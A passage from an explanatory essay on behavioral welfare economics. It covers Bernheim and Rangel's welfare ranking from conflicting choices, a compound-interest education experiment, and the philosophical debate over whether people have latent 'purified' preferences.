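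Another option is to treat the person at each moment as a separate individual and to recommend only what all of them would accept. This avoids taking sides, but it gives the consultant no advice, since the woman who made the plan and the woman who abandoned it disagree. Another problem is that today's choices can't change what a person consumed last year, so they can't reveal how much that person values the past. Some economists have assumed that people don't value it at all, which Bernheim considers arbitrary and probably false.

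### One model, three readings

Economists disagree about which half of the consultant's behaviour to trust. Bernheim's clearest example shows that they can disagree about welfare even when they agree completely about how someone chooses. Suppose research establishes that each option x has two scores, u(x) and s(x), and that people discard every option whose u is below a threshold t, then choose the remaining option with the highest s.

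Norman, who now has a doctorate in economics, reads u as utility and s as salience, or how strongly an option catches the eye. On his reading, people choose the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma, who also has a doctorate, reads u as salience and s as utility. She thinks people notice only options that are salient enough, then choose the best of those. Their daughter Felicity thinks u and s both measure things people want and struggle to reconcile.

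With made-up scores and a threshold of 5, the disagreement might look like this:

| Lunch | u | s | Norman | Norma | Felicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 9 | 2 | Best | Worst | Best on u |
| Sandwich (chosen) | 6 | 5 | Second best | Second best | In between on both |
| Cake | 3 | 8 | Worst | Best, but overlooked | Best on s |

All three predict that the customer will take the sandwich. Norman would advise a cafeteria manager to make the soup more prominent, Norma would advise the same for the cake, and Felicity would want to know how to weigh u against s before moving anything. Observing more lunches would not settle their disagreement, because all three would predict those choices correctly too.

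Norman and Norma could also ask customers how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rose with u but not with s, Norma might concede. Bernheim expects that it would rise with both, since attractive options tend to be noticeable, and that the two would keep arguing for years over which survey to trust.

Salant and Rubinstein give a related example in which better data on the frame do help. A shopper considers the first n options that catch her attention and buys the one she likes best. Suppose she notices x, then y, then z, but likes z best and x least. Depending on n, she will buy x, y or z. A second shopper who notices z first and x last, but likes x best and z least, will also buy any of the three. An observer who doesn't know n sees the same set of purchases from both, although they have opposite tastes. An observer who knows n can tell them apart, because each shopper buys the option she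 notices first when n is 1 and the one she likes best when n is 3. This still assumes that people choose well when they consider every option, and Salant and Rubinstein themselves regard the step from choice to well-being as a strong assumption.

In practice, economists seldom know even which model of behaviour is right. Bernheim complains that they keep proposing new theories of well-known anomalies, such as the gap between sellers' and choosers' valuations of a mug, and rarely discard old ones. Some of these theories predict exactly the same choices. Others make different predictions in principle, but behaviour varies so much with the details of a situation that their supporters can usually explain away a failed prediction.

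Kőszegi and Rabin accept that choices alone cannot settle questions of welfare, a problem for which AI researchers have since proved a formal version, but they deny that this counts specially against correcting mistakes. Standard economics has the same problem, as they show with a grim example. Imagine someone whose well-being depends on what was on the menu as well as on what she gets:

u(death, when only death is available) > u(cake, when both are available) > u(death, when both are available).

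She always chooses cake over a painful death, yet she would be best off if somebody imposed the death on her without offering the cake. As with the person who splits money to avoid guilt, none of her choices could reveal this. Economists dismiss the idea because it is absurd, not because they have data against it.

Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that economists cannot avoid making some untestable assumptions, so they should ask how reasonable those assumptions are. This strongly supports correcting Fiona's odds, because hardly anyone would dispute that she wants money equally whether the coin lands heads or tails. It gives much less support for calling the consultant's choice about Saturday a mistake, because the assumption needed to do so is itself disputed.

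## Measuring welfare from choices without assuming true preferences

To model a mistake and then remove it, an economist needs a theory of what people want, a theory of how psychology distorts it, and some reason to trust both. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, look for a way to measure welfare with fewer assumptions. They accept that some of a person's choices conflict and use only the rest. If someone always takes an apple over a pear, the apple is better for them. If their choice depends on how the options are presented, the economist leaves the two unranked.

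In that paper, Bernheim and Rangel suggested that choices guide welfare judgments "because they are choices", whether or not they reflect anything else. That view makes it hard to explain why some choices should count less than others. In 2016 Bernheim argued instead for deferring to choices because people try to pick what they judge to be best for themselves, though that judgment can rest on a misunderstanding. In his revised approach, an economist first decides which choices deserve deference, a set called the welfare-relevant domain, and then ranks the options using only those choices.

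### Judgments instead of preferences

Bernheim doubts that people have a complete ranking of their options in their heads. A man may be worried about money, pleased with a success at work and irritated by a mosquito bite without any overall sensation of how well he is doing. If a choice affects several of these things, he weighs them up on the spot, and next time he may weigh them differently because something else has caught his attention. Two conflicting choices can then both be sincere, and neither has to be a distorted version of a "true" preference. Even consistent choices wouldn't prove that he had a true preference because, as Bernheim noted in 2008, someone who works down a fixed checklist can choose as consistently as someone who maximises a utility function.

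Some judgments still deserve more respect than others. A direct judgment concerns outcomes that a person cares about for their own sake, and an indirect judgment concerns things that lead to those outcomes. Suppose Norma can take either a red box or a yellow box, both closed. There are apples in the red box and pears in the yellow one. She looked inside both earlier but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she takes the yellow box and ends up with the fruit she likes least. Her indirect judgment about the boxes was faulty by the standard of her direct judgments about fruit, which were not mistaken.

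Perhaps Norma wants fruit only for the pleasure of eating it. In that case her choice between fruits is an indirect judgment too. Bernheim accepts this, but replies that as long as she knows what apples and pears are like to eat, her choice between two open boxes will reflect what she cares about. This reply is less reassuring when the experience is unfamiliar. Someone choosing a house may know exactly how long the commute will be and still misjudge how it will feel.

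Bernheim keeps the premise that people are the best judges of their own well-being, but only for direct judgments and correctly informed indirect ones. He argues that behavioral economists have found many reasons to question indirect judgments but have not shown that direct judgments are mistaken, for example that someone likes apples too much. An analyst who thinks Norma likes apples too much is disagreeing with her about what makes a good life.

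Bernheim relies on choices rather than reports of happiness, even though he doesn't assume that choices reveal a true preference. He argues that a policymaker has to select something for Norma's benefit, and that Norma weighs her options for the same purpose when she chooses for herself. She answers a survey for other reasons, and her answer depends on how she understands the words. At a party she may say that wine would make her happier, but still choose soda because she has to drive home. Bernheim would use surveys mainly to predict what informed people would choose on matters they never get to decide, such as how much to spend on preventing oil spills.

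### Mistakes without true preferences

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against the chooser's true preferences. But they usually infer those preferences from the choices that remain after they discard the mistaken ones. The definition is circular, because they need to know the preferences to decide which choices to discard.

Bernheim looks for a better definition by starting with a mistake that nobody would dispute. American visitors to London often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, and some of them are injured or killed. Anyone who pulls such a visitor out of the path of a bus can expect thanks. It is tempting to say that the visitor's choice is a mistake because it is obviously stupid, but that is hardly an objective test. Regret is not a good test either, because it favours what people think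 afterwards over what they thought at the time. Instead, Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- **Characterization failure.** The person chooses on a wrong understanding of the options or their results, given the information they have.
- **A different choice without the failure.** In a setting where the person understands the options correctly, they would choose something else that was available.

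The pedestrian meets both conditions. He has the information he needs but acts as if the road were clear, and when he does look to the right and sees a bus, he waits. An economist can establish this without a theory of his true preferences, using what he says ("I thought it was safe to cross"), the fact that he looked only one way, and how he behaves when he looks both ways.

A misunderstanding alone isn't enough. If Norma liked pears better than apples, she would have taken the yellow box even with a perfect memory, so her false belief about bananas would have done no harm. Wishing she had apples when she opens the box isn't enough either, since she may just have changed her mind. If she says that she had forgotten about the pears and would otherwise have taken the red box, her remark is evidence for both conditions.

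This test is narrower than the informed-preference standard. Suppose a diner with a nut allergy orders a dish and has no way of knowing that it contains nuts. The order is not a mistake in Bernheim's sense, because the diner has not misread the available information. The waiter still has a reason not to serve the dish, based on Bernheim's premise about correctly informed judgments.

The test also requires less information than a full model of the error. The economist needs to know that Norma forgot about the pears and would have chosen differently if she had remembered, but doesn't need to know that she was expecting bananas.

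In their analysis of the gambler's fallacy, Kőszegi and Rabin inferred a gambler's mistaken beliefs about the odds from her bets on coin flips. This worked only because they knew the true odds and assumed that she valued money equally however the coin landed. Bernheim would instead start by asking her factual questions to check whether she misunderstands probability. He would then rename the sides of the coin after every flip (cats and dogs, then pinot noir and cabernet) without telling her which name belongs to which side, so that she could no longer think one side was "due". He would include her bets on the renamed coin in the welfare-relevant domain and exclude her original bets.

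A similar check can work when nobody knows the true odds. Norma has just taken a physics test and would pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes. When asked about her record, she says she has passed 70 percent of her science tests, but she has actually passed 90 percent. After a reminder, she would pay up to $80. If further questions turn up no other errors, an economist can use the $80 figure to conclude that she loses $10 by turning the security down at a price of $70. The economist doesn't need to know how likely she is to pass, or whether she would enjoy the money more after passing than after failing.

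### Ranking options by the choices that remain

The choices that survive this test may still conflict. Bernheim and Rangel therefore rank options by the unambiguous choice relation, P*:

x P* y if, within the welfare-relevant domain, the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose Norma always chooses an apple when one is available, and chooses an orange only when there is no other fruit. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the frame.

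| Comparison | Norma's choices | Ranking by P* |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and any other fruit | Never the other fruit | Apple is better |
| Pear or banana, and orange | Never the orange | Pear and banana are both better |
| Pear and banana | Depends on the frame | None |

Replacing Norma's orange with one of the other fruits makes her better off, but it is unclear whether replacing her pear with a banana does. If all her choices were consistent, P* would be the same as the ordinary revealed-preference ranking.

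One could invent other ways to rank options from conflicting choices. Bernheim argues for P* by listing three properties that any welfare ranking W should have, where x W y means that x is better for the person than y:

- **Acyclicity.** W never runs in a circle, as it would if an apple were better than a pear, a pear better than a banana, and a banana better than an apple.
- **Respect for unambiguous choice.** If the person never chooses y when x is available, then x W y.
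- **Consistency with the domain.** If the person chooses x from a menu in the welfare-relevant domain, W does not rank anything else on that menu above x.

Welfare judgments must be consistent with the domain because the economist has already removed every choice that the evidence shows to be a mistake. An economist who now said that something better than x was on the menu would be calling the choice of x a mistake too, without new evidence.

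P* is the only ranking with all three properties. Let W be any ranking that has them. Because W respects unambiguous choice, it must include every ranking in P*. Suppose W also ranked x above y where P* does not. Then the person sometimes chooses y when x is available, so W would violate consistency with the domain. W is therefore the same as P*.

P* itself also has the properties. It respects unambiguous choice by definition. It is consistent with the domain because a person who chooses x from a menu has chosen it while everything else on that menu was available. It also has no cycles. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that the person is offered all three. Choosing x would contradict z P* x, choosing y would contradict x P* y, and choosing z would contradict y P* z. The same argument works for longer cycles.

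This last step assumes that the domain includes a choice from all three options at once, which Bernheim and Rangel ensure by assuming that it includes every finite menu in at least one frame. Without that choice, P* is cyclic for someone who picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}, and no ranking has all three properties. If the person also picks x from {x, y, z}, then x P* y and y P* z, but x and z are unranked because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available. This removes the cycle without anyone having to decide which of the three original choices to reverse.

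The assumption can fail in practice. People tend to favour the candidates at the top of a ballot, and Bernheim suggests that if this happens only with three or more options, an economist could accept only the choices between two. But choices between pairs can be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), so the economist would have to check for this.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning ranking that never overrules a choice in the domain, meaning that it includes every comparison found in any such ranking. Never overruling a choice does not by itself make a ranking useful, because a ranking that left every pair of options unranked would also meet that condition.

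### Ranges instead of single values

Suppose one person gave both median valuations from the mug experiment, $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser, and understood the options each time. Both choices then belong in the domain.

| Cash instead of the mug | As a chooser | As a seller | Ranking by P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $3.12 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug is better |
| Between $3.12 and $7.12 | Takes the cash | Keeps the mug | None |
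| More than $7.12 | Takes the cash | Takes the cash | Cash is better |

This person's choices show only that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to them. If a university is deciding whether to give them a mug or the money it costs, the mug is better at a cost of $2 and the money is better at $8, but P* does not rank the two at $5.

Bernheim extends this to policies that change many things at once. Suppose that people act as if they were maximising m + U(x, f), where m is money, x is everything else they care about, and f is the frame. A policy that changes x₀ to x₁ is then worth

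at least the smallest value of U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f) across frames, and at most the largest.

The policy makes a person better off if it costs them less than the lower figure, and worse off if it costs them more than the higher figure. Evidence that rules out a frame can only narrow the range.

The same reasoning applies to the consultant who planned to work on a Saturday and then spent it with her family. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the time of choosing as a frame. We can't tell from her choices whether the plan or the change of mind was the mistake, so unless there is evidence of a misunderstanding, they would not rank either working or spending the day with her family above the other.

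Choices in one frame can also help evaluate a nudge in another. Suppose Norman knows little about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would lead him to save 10 percent of his income, but they wouldn't teach him anything. Bernheim imagines a third frame, in which an adviser explains the consequences of saving without recommending anything. Suppose Norman understands the explanation and then saves 8 percent, but would choose 10 percent over nothing if those were the only options. The advertisements are then better for him than no intervention. Advice for everyone would be better still, but it may be too expensive. The argument doesn't depend on the planner's opinion of thrift, but it does require an adviser who can explain saving without praising it.

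### An experiment with compound interest

In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (2021; journal version 2022), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used the distinction between clear and confusing frames to test financial education. Researchers usually judge such education by whether people do better on a test or change their behaviour in the expected direction. Neither result shows that people choose better, since someone already saving enough may respond by saving too much.

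Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk valued ten future payments twice, once from a simple description and once from a complex one. The simple description gave the amount and the date, such as $20 in 72 days. The complex description gave an investment that would grow to about the same amount, such as $10 at 1 percent a day, compounded daily, for 72 days. Nobody told the participants that the descriptions matched. For each description, they chose between the future payment and a series of immediate sums from $0 to $20, knowing that a random draw might select any of these choices for real payment.

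Suppose someone values a future payment at $14 when its description is simple and at $11 when it is complex. If offered the payment for $12 with the complex description, they would refuse it, despite valuing it at $14 with the simple one. The most they can lose this way is the $3 gap between the two valuations. Ambuehl and colleagues measured the average gap as a share of the future payment.

Before the valuations, some participants watched a video about compound interest based on a popular investment guide, and a control group watched one on another financial topic. Experiment A had 504 participants across four groups and used only the videos. Experiment B had 401 participants, and both groups also worked through practice problems with automated feedback.

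| | A: control | A: video | B: control | B: video and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about compound interest | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Value of a future dollar, complex description | 59 cents | 73 cents | 60 cents | 75 cents |
| Average gap per future dollar | 24.4 cents | 22.9 cents | 25.7 cents | 18.6 cents |

By the usual measures, the two lessons were about equally successful. People knew more and valued the investments more highly, as one would hope if they had been underestimating compound growth. But the lesson with practice reduced the gap by 28 percent, while the video alone had no statistically significant effect on it. Only about 60 percent of each control group underestimated compound interest, so the video alone, which raised valuations generally, helped those people but harmed the others. The lesson with practice raised valuations only among people who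 would otherwise have undervalued the investments.

The two other groups in Experiment A saw different parts of the video. One group learned the rule of 72, a quick way to estimate how long an investment takes to double, without the rhetoric. They got 65 percent of the test right, but their valuations hardly differed from the control group's. The other group saw a simple explanation of compounding and the rhetoric, including Einstein's supposed remark that compounding is the most powerful force in the universe. They got only 49 percent right but valued a future dollar at 78 cents. So the full video seems to have changed behaviour mainly through its rhetoric.

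The gap can shrink even when people learn little, which is a problem for the measure. The group that saw the rhetoric had an average gap of 19.8 cents, significantly smaller than the control group's 24.4 cents. When most people undervalue something, praising it can bring their valuations closer to the right value. That may be a real benefit with these ten investments, but praise would do harm with an investment that people already overvalued.

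People may also have misjudged the payments that were described simply. In Experiment A, they valued a dollar in 72 days at only about 70 cents, perhaps because they were impatient or doubted that the money would come. Ambuehl and colleagues show that, under fairly broad conditions, biases of this kind multiply the measured loss by roughly the same factor whichever lesson people receive, so the comparison between lessons can be right even if the figures in cents are wrong. The lesson with practice also raised valuations of the simply described payments by 7 or 8 cents, but its advantage remained after correcting for this increase.

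The experiment is good evidence that an economist can find and measure a misunderstanding without modelling how people value risk and time. It does not test P*, because counting only the valuations given under the simple descriptions left one valuation of each payment, so there was no conflict to resolve.

### When P* ranks very little

A single choice can cancel a ranking, no matter how often the person has chosen the other way. If Norma takes an apple instead of a pear 999 times and then takes the pear once, in some unusual frame where she understood her options, P* no longer ranks the apple above the pear. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if the domain included every conceivable situation, such conflicts might make choice almost useless as a guide.

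They also discuss a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be the best option, since the shopper does so when all thirty are available, but strawberry may be too, since the shopper chooses it when the decision is easier. P* allows either conclusion, which is reasonable but gives little guidance to someone choosing on the shopper's behalf.

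Bernheim replies that such gaps reflect the limits of what economists know, and that admitting them is honest. An economist who wants a more precise answer can look for evidence that some of the choices rest on misunderstandings. The gaps may also be small. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* approaches the ordinary ranking as the conflicts between choices shrink, and Bernheim reports that the range was surprisingly narrow in a study of default pension contributions.

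This is a good answer for an economist writing a report, but it is less useful to an official who has to set a default, or to the university, which has to decide whether to hand out $5 mugs. They would have to decide on other grounds, such as fairness or administrative cost, and could not present the decision as what each student really wanted.

P* may also seem to rank more options than it does. Its definition covers every choice a person would make in the domain, but economists have usually observed only a few. If nobody has offered Norma a pear in the frame where she would take it, the apple will seem unambiguously better. Further experiments may remove that ranking.

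### Who decides which choices count?

P* uses only the choices that the economist has not removed, so its results depend heavily on which ones are removed, and reasonable people can disagree about that. An office worker in Amsterdam ordered an apple, then a week later took a Mars bar instead, late in the afternoon. The worker knew what both snacks were, so by Bernheim's test there is no sign of a misunderstanding. Both choices therefore count, and the snacks are unranked. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* describes another approach, on which only choices made after rational deliberation are reliable evidence of welfare. If being about to eat makes people impulsive, most versions of that approach would favour the apple. The two approaches give different answers, although neither has to begin with a list of what the worker truly prefers.

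Addiction is a harder case for Bernheim's own test. He and Rangel argue that addictive drugs disrupt a system in the brain that learns which cues predict a reward, so that people who see those cues expect too much from the drug. He counts this as characterization failure. But an addict may answer every factual question about the drug correctly. If an exaggerated expectation in the brain is enough to count as a misunderstanding, we would need a reason to think that the hungry worker's expectations of a Mars bar are not exaggerated too.

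Bernheim does not claim that his method removes judgment. He wants economists to state their reasons for excluding a choice, so that others can examine them, and to show how the results change if different choices are excluded. By this standard, he faults a well-known study of sales taxes for assuming, without proof, that shoppers misunderstood prices. A conflict between two choices doesn't prove that someone misunderstood, because both may be permissible ways to trade off the things that matter to them, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues on the LSE's blog.

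Bernheim also limits what an economist can claim about hidden preferences. Suppose Norman never orders salad, and an economist says he prefers it but habit always stops him. Bernheim would want to see Norman choose salad in some setting where the habit doesn't affect him. If there is no such setting, the economist has probably invented the preference.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should be explicit about the values behind such decisions. They most want to keep normative individualism, the idea that judgments about a person's welfare should rest on that person's own choices and not on a standard fixed in advance. P* fits this well, but individualism alone doesn't settle what to do when the choices conflict. Consumer sovereignty resolves the conflict by treating whatever people choose in each situation as best for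 them there, but it doesn't allow for people making mistakes. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker version, which defers to a choice only if the person is aware of the irrelevant features that influenced it.

This would change the result for the mug. The seller who asks for $7.12 understands both the mug and the money, so the choice counts by Bernheim's test. But the seller may not know that owning the mug has raised their asking price, and on the weaker version of sovereignty that would be a reason to hesitate before counting the choice. If an economist told the seller about the effect, the seller might lower the price or keep it the same.

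Both approaches also rely on a prior judgment that owning the mug is irrelevant to how good it is to have. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line between frames and outcomes in different places, and say that their method at least shows when a disagreement about welfare comes from this difference. If giving up a mug is worse for the seller than never having had one, then $7.12 and $3.12 are prices for two different things and do not conflict.

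## The objection that there is no inner rational agent

When a person's choices conflict and nothing suggests a misunderstanding, Bernheim and Rangel leave the options unranked. Economists who purify preferences rank them, because they assume the person has a consistent latent preference underlying the conflicting choices. Infante and colleagues argue that people often have no such preference.

Critics had already objected that planners can't discover people's latent preferences, and that acting on them may not respect autonomy. Both objections could hold even if everyone had latent preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to Hausman, that their objection is more basic, because they see no general reason to think that such preferences exist.

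Critics call the supposed owner of purified preferences the inner rational agent, though nobody believes such an agent literally exists. They argue that purification treats people as if they had a permanent ability to reach consistent judgments by error-free reasoning, with ordinary psychology as a faulty shell around it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs:

1. Purification measures welfare by the preferences a person would reveal without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control.
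2. These latent preferences are subjective, meaning that they express the person's own judgments about what is good for them.
3. They rank every pair of options at stake, and they do not vary with the frame.
4. Subjective preferences with these properties have to come from some process of reasoning that the person could carry out.
5. Neither psychology nor decision theory describes such a process.
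6. So economists have no general reason to believe in latent preferences, or to call a choice a mistake just because it varies with the frame.

The second premise follows from the promise to make people better off as judged by themselves. An economist with an objective measure of welfare could use it directly, without asking what the person would choose if they made no errors.

The third premise is needed because a planner must have a standard for choosing between frames, and latent preferences that changed with the frame couldn't provide one. The fourth explains why consistency needs a source. Electricity tariffs can be ranked by price even when customers fail to find the cheapest one, but there is no similar measure for ranking cake and fruit, so any consistency in a customer's preferences between them has to come from how the customer thinks about them.

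The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise. Psychological theories of attention explain both of a customer's conflicting choices in the same way. The customer pays more attention to whatever is at the front of the counter, so its good points count for more. Calling one pattern of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

A choice can be a mistake even if psychologists don't need the idea of error to explain it. An engineer can explain a faulty calculator's output entirely by its circuits, but the answer is still wrong by the standards of arithmetic. Similarly, the customer would be making a mistake if sound reasoning showed that the fruit was better. The argument therefore depends on what sound reasoning can show.

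The axioms of decision theory describe consistent preferences without explaining how anyone arrives at them. Hausman's 2012 book goes further, treating a preference as a judgment about which option is more valuable once the person has considered everything relevant. If x is more valuable than y, and y than z, then x must be more valuable than z, so transitivity follows from the meaning of "more valuable". A dish's place on the counter doesn't affect its value, so it shouldn't affect the preference either. But Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning will always produce a ranking. Preferences must be complete only if they are to settle every choice, and Infante and colleagues build their main example on the possibility that reasoning leaves some options unranked.

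### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein mock economists for writing as if people had Einstein's intelligence, the memory of an IBM supercomputer and Gandhi's willpower. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all three and knows everything in every publication and database. Otherwise he is exactly like Joe, an ordinary customer who chooses between cream cake and fruit by picking whichever is more prominent, and would pay a little extra to have it.

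By the standard in *Nudge*, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's latent preferences. So a director who wants to arrange the counter for Joe's benefit needs to know whether SuperReasoner would choose the same dish in both layouts.

The economist Michael Bacharach's work on frames gives one reason to doubt it. Joe may see a choice between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and on another day between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". If he takes the cake one day and the apple the other, his choices conflict only for a theorist who treats cake at the front and cake at the back as the same thing. This defence of Joe is weak, because he would probably agree that a cake's position makes no difference to how good it is.

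The better argument grants that position is irrelevant, so SuperReasoner cannot value the cake more for being at the front. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may not have a formula for trading enjoyment against health, and neither behavioural economics nor decision theory shows that one exists. Suppose his reasoning leaves the two unranked. He still has to eat something, and like Joe he feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If he had concluded that the fruit was better, his willpower would have let him resist the cake. Since he has not concluded this, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the cake.

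Indifference doesn't explain Joe's choices. If he were indifferent between the dishes, he would choose whichever one was slightly discounted, in either layout. Instead he would pay extra for the cake in one layout and for the fruit in the other.

The risk of losing money, like the stamp collector who trades in a circle, does not show that a rational person must settle on a ranking, because refusing every swap also removes that risk. Someone who refuses every swap will keep a mug if given a mug and chocolate if given chocolate, and no single ranking of the two explains this behaviour. Even if reason did require SuperReasoner to adopt a ranking and keep to it, he could choose one by tossing a coin, and the director would learn nothing about Joe from the result.

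The story shows that perfect reasoning might leave a gap in a customer's preferences, not that it does so for any particular customer. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) describes the critics as making the stronger claim that true preferences at least sometimes depend on context. But the weaker claim is enough to challenge a method that assigns everyone a complete ranking in advance.

### Fast and slow thinking

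Psychologists often divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2, and Thaler and Sunstein use this division. System 2 can't simply be assumed to be the inner rational agent, because slow thinking isn't necessarily consistent. The automatic processes evolved first, and they must have been able to guide successful action by themselves. Reflection came later and, in Kahneman's description, helps when the automatic processes run into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect that reflection could rank cake and fruit without them.

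Economists have built models in which a far-sighted system competes with an impulsive one. These models fit a drug user who keeps trying to quit, or a former user who avoids places that might bring on a craving. They are less convincing in other cases. For example, one model supposes that students avoid small gambles in laboratories because they have limited their own access to cash to control their spending.

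Allais's gambles show that a choice can depart from the standard theory without any mistake for System 2 to correct. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains, raising the chance of a prize from 99 to 100 percent adds 0.088 to its weight in the decision, while raising it from 10 to 11 percent adds only 0.009. Purification treats this difference as a distortion of the probabilities. Yet the people making these choices have just read the probabilities, and if asked how likely a 1 percent outcome is, they would presumably say 1 percent. They choose as if they held a false belief, but unlike a gambler who thinks tails is "due", they have no false belief to correct.

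### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman (2016) replies to this objection in *On the Econ within*, questioning whether purification lacks a psychological basis. He thinks economists can identify some purified preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts about the actual Joe justify saying that his purified preference is for fruit.

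Infante and colleagues answer by adding to the story. Joe also values life's small pleasures and thinks that people can be too strict about keeping resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. When he is hungry in the cafeteria, he thinks the cake is worth it, and he would regret having to eat the fruit if he had brought too little money for the cake. Asking Joe which self is the real one doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

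This is a good answer to anyone who treats regret as decisive, but it changes the example. If Joe says at the mirror, at the doctor's and at the counter that he wants the fruit, and then takes the cake, his considered judgments agree and only his action departs from them. Hausman can call that a failure of self-control without assuming an inner rational agent. To find out whether a particular customer is like this, an economist would have to ask that customer in more than one place.

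Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Experiments on preference reversal show why this is difficult. Many people choose a good chance of a modest prize over a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the small chance of a large prize when they value the two separately. Choosing and pricing both seem to be unbiased ways to elicit preferences, yet they produce opposite rankings.

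### Coherence without an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck instead bases purification on what he calls structural rationality, which people have when their attitudes fit together, however they came to have them. The inner agent seems necessary only if being rational means having reasoned in the right way. On Beck's account, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to what they are now. Nobody has to carry out any hidden reasoning, since a friend could point out where the person's attitudes conflict.

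Coherence requires, among other things, that people who intend an end also intend any step within their power that they believe is necessary for it. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing the fruit. He knows that the choice is his, but he intends to take the cake. He would become coherent if he intended to take the fruit instead.

Joe can make his intentions coherent by giving up the cake or by giving up on staying healthy. Each repair changes one intention, so coherence alone doesn't favour either. Beck accepts this and breaks the tie by appealing to the common view that health is generally good for people. Like Hausman, he treats preferences as evidence of welfare, so he can use other evidence as well. If Joe's attitudes were already coherent and he preferred the cake, that preference would normally count for more than a general view about health.

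Beck's account avoids the objection that it invents an inner agent. But the tie-breaker comes from outside Joe, so the resulting ranking is no longer simply his own judgment. The example also relies on the belief that one slice of cake is incompatible with staying healthy, which few people hold. If Joe intends to eat well on the whole, he can take the cake today without incoherence, so his preferences don't need to be purified.

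### Desires in place of preferences

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) presents defenders of latent preferences with a dilemma. If these preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who makes Allais's conflicting choices is acting against their own better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but this wouldn't justify taking books away from someone who doesn't.

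Thoma's solution is to treat people's desires about the features of options, such as taste, price and healthiness, as more basic than their preferences between whole options. People form a preference by weighing up these features, so the preference can be wrong by their own standard. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth may turn down a mince pie because they believe it contains meat. An economist who knows that it doesn't can disregard that choice without questioning anything the vegetarian cares about.

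On this view, economists should defer to people's choices because they are usually good evidence of how to satisfy these desires, and should overrule a choice only with strong evidence that it was a mistake. People who make conflicting choices without misunderstanding anything may just be weighing the same desires differently each time, so Thoma concludes that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives the objection.

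In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden replies that desires can depend on context as much as preferences do. People tend to give more weight to whatever they are thinking about, including their health and their pleasures. This would be a serious problem if Thoma's view required each desire to have a fixed strength, but the correction for the mince pie requires only that the vegetarian wants something sweet and doesn't want meat. Rearranging the counter would change few vegetarians' aversion to meat. Where desires do shift, economists can rank fewer pairs of options, which Thoma's view allows.

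Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, extends the argument to people who ought to be more consistent than they are. Imagine someone choosing between three flats at the same rent:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Medium | Short |
| B | Medium | Short | Long |
| C | Large | Long | Medium |

A renter who compares homes two at a time by counting their advantages will prefer B to A for its size and commute, C to B for its size and surroundings, and A to C for its commute and surroundings. An estate agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could profit from this indefinitely. Thoma grants that the renter should therefore settle on a consistent ranking. But the renter may never have decided how much space is worth an extra ten minutes on the train. In that case, neither decision theory nor the renter's own desires determine which ranking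 to adopt.

The fact that people ought to have precise preferences does not mean that an economist can measure their welfare precisely before they have formed those preferences. Thoma warns that planners who assume otherwise tend to fill the gaps in people's preferences with their own values. In a cafeteria, they usually assume that customers really want the healthier dish, when the customers' desires might support either.

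### Which axiom to give up

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, identify four axioms that economists use to define welfare. In plain words, they are:

- **Normative individualism.** What is good for people depends on their own preferences.
- **Behavioural context-independence.** People's choices do not vary with the context.
- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for a person does not vary with the context.
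- **Consumer sovereignty.** What a person chooses in a context is better for them, in that context, than the alternatives.

Joe's choices show why the axioms conflict. He takes the cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is at the front, which violates the second axiom. Consumer sovereignty implies that the cake is better for him in one layout and the fruit is better in the other, but normative context-independence requires the same dish to be better in both. An economist who wants to judge Joe's welfare by his own preferences therefore has to give up or weaken one of these two axioms.

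| Approach | Axioms it gives up | Conclusion about Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard welfare economics | None | Assumes that people like Joe don't exist |
| Purification, including Hausman's and Beck's versions | Behavioural context-independence and consumer sovereignty | At least one of his choices is a mistake |
| Deferring to each choice, as Sugden favours | Behavioural and normative context-independence | Each choice stands in its own context |
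| Bernheim and Rangel, with Thoma's defence | Behavioural context-independence and part of consumer sovereignty | Neither dish ranks above the other |
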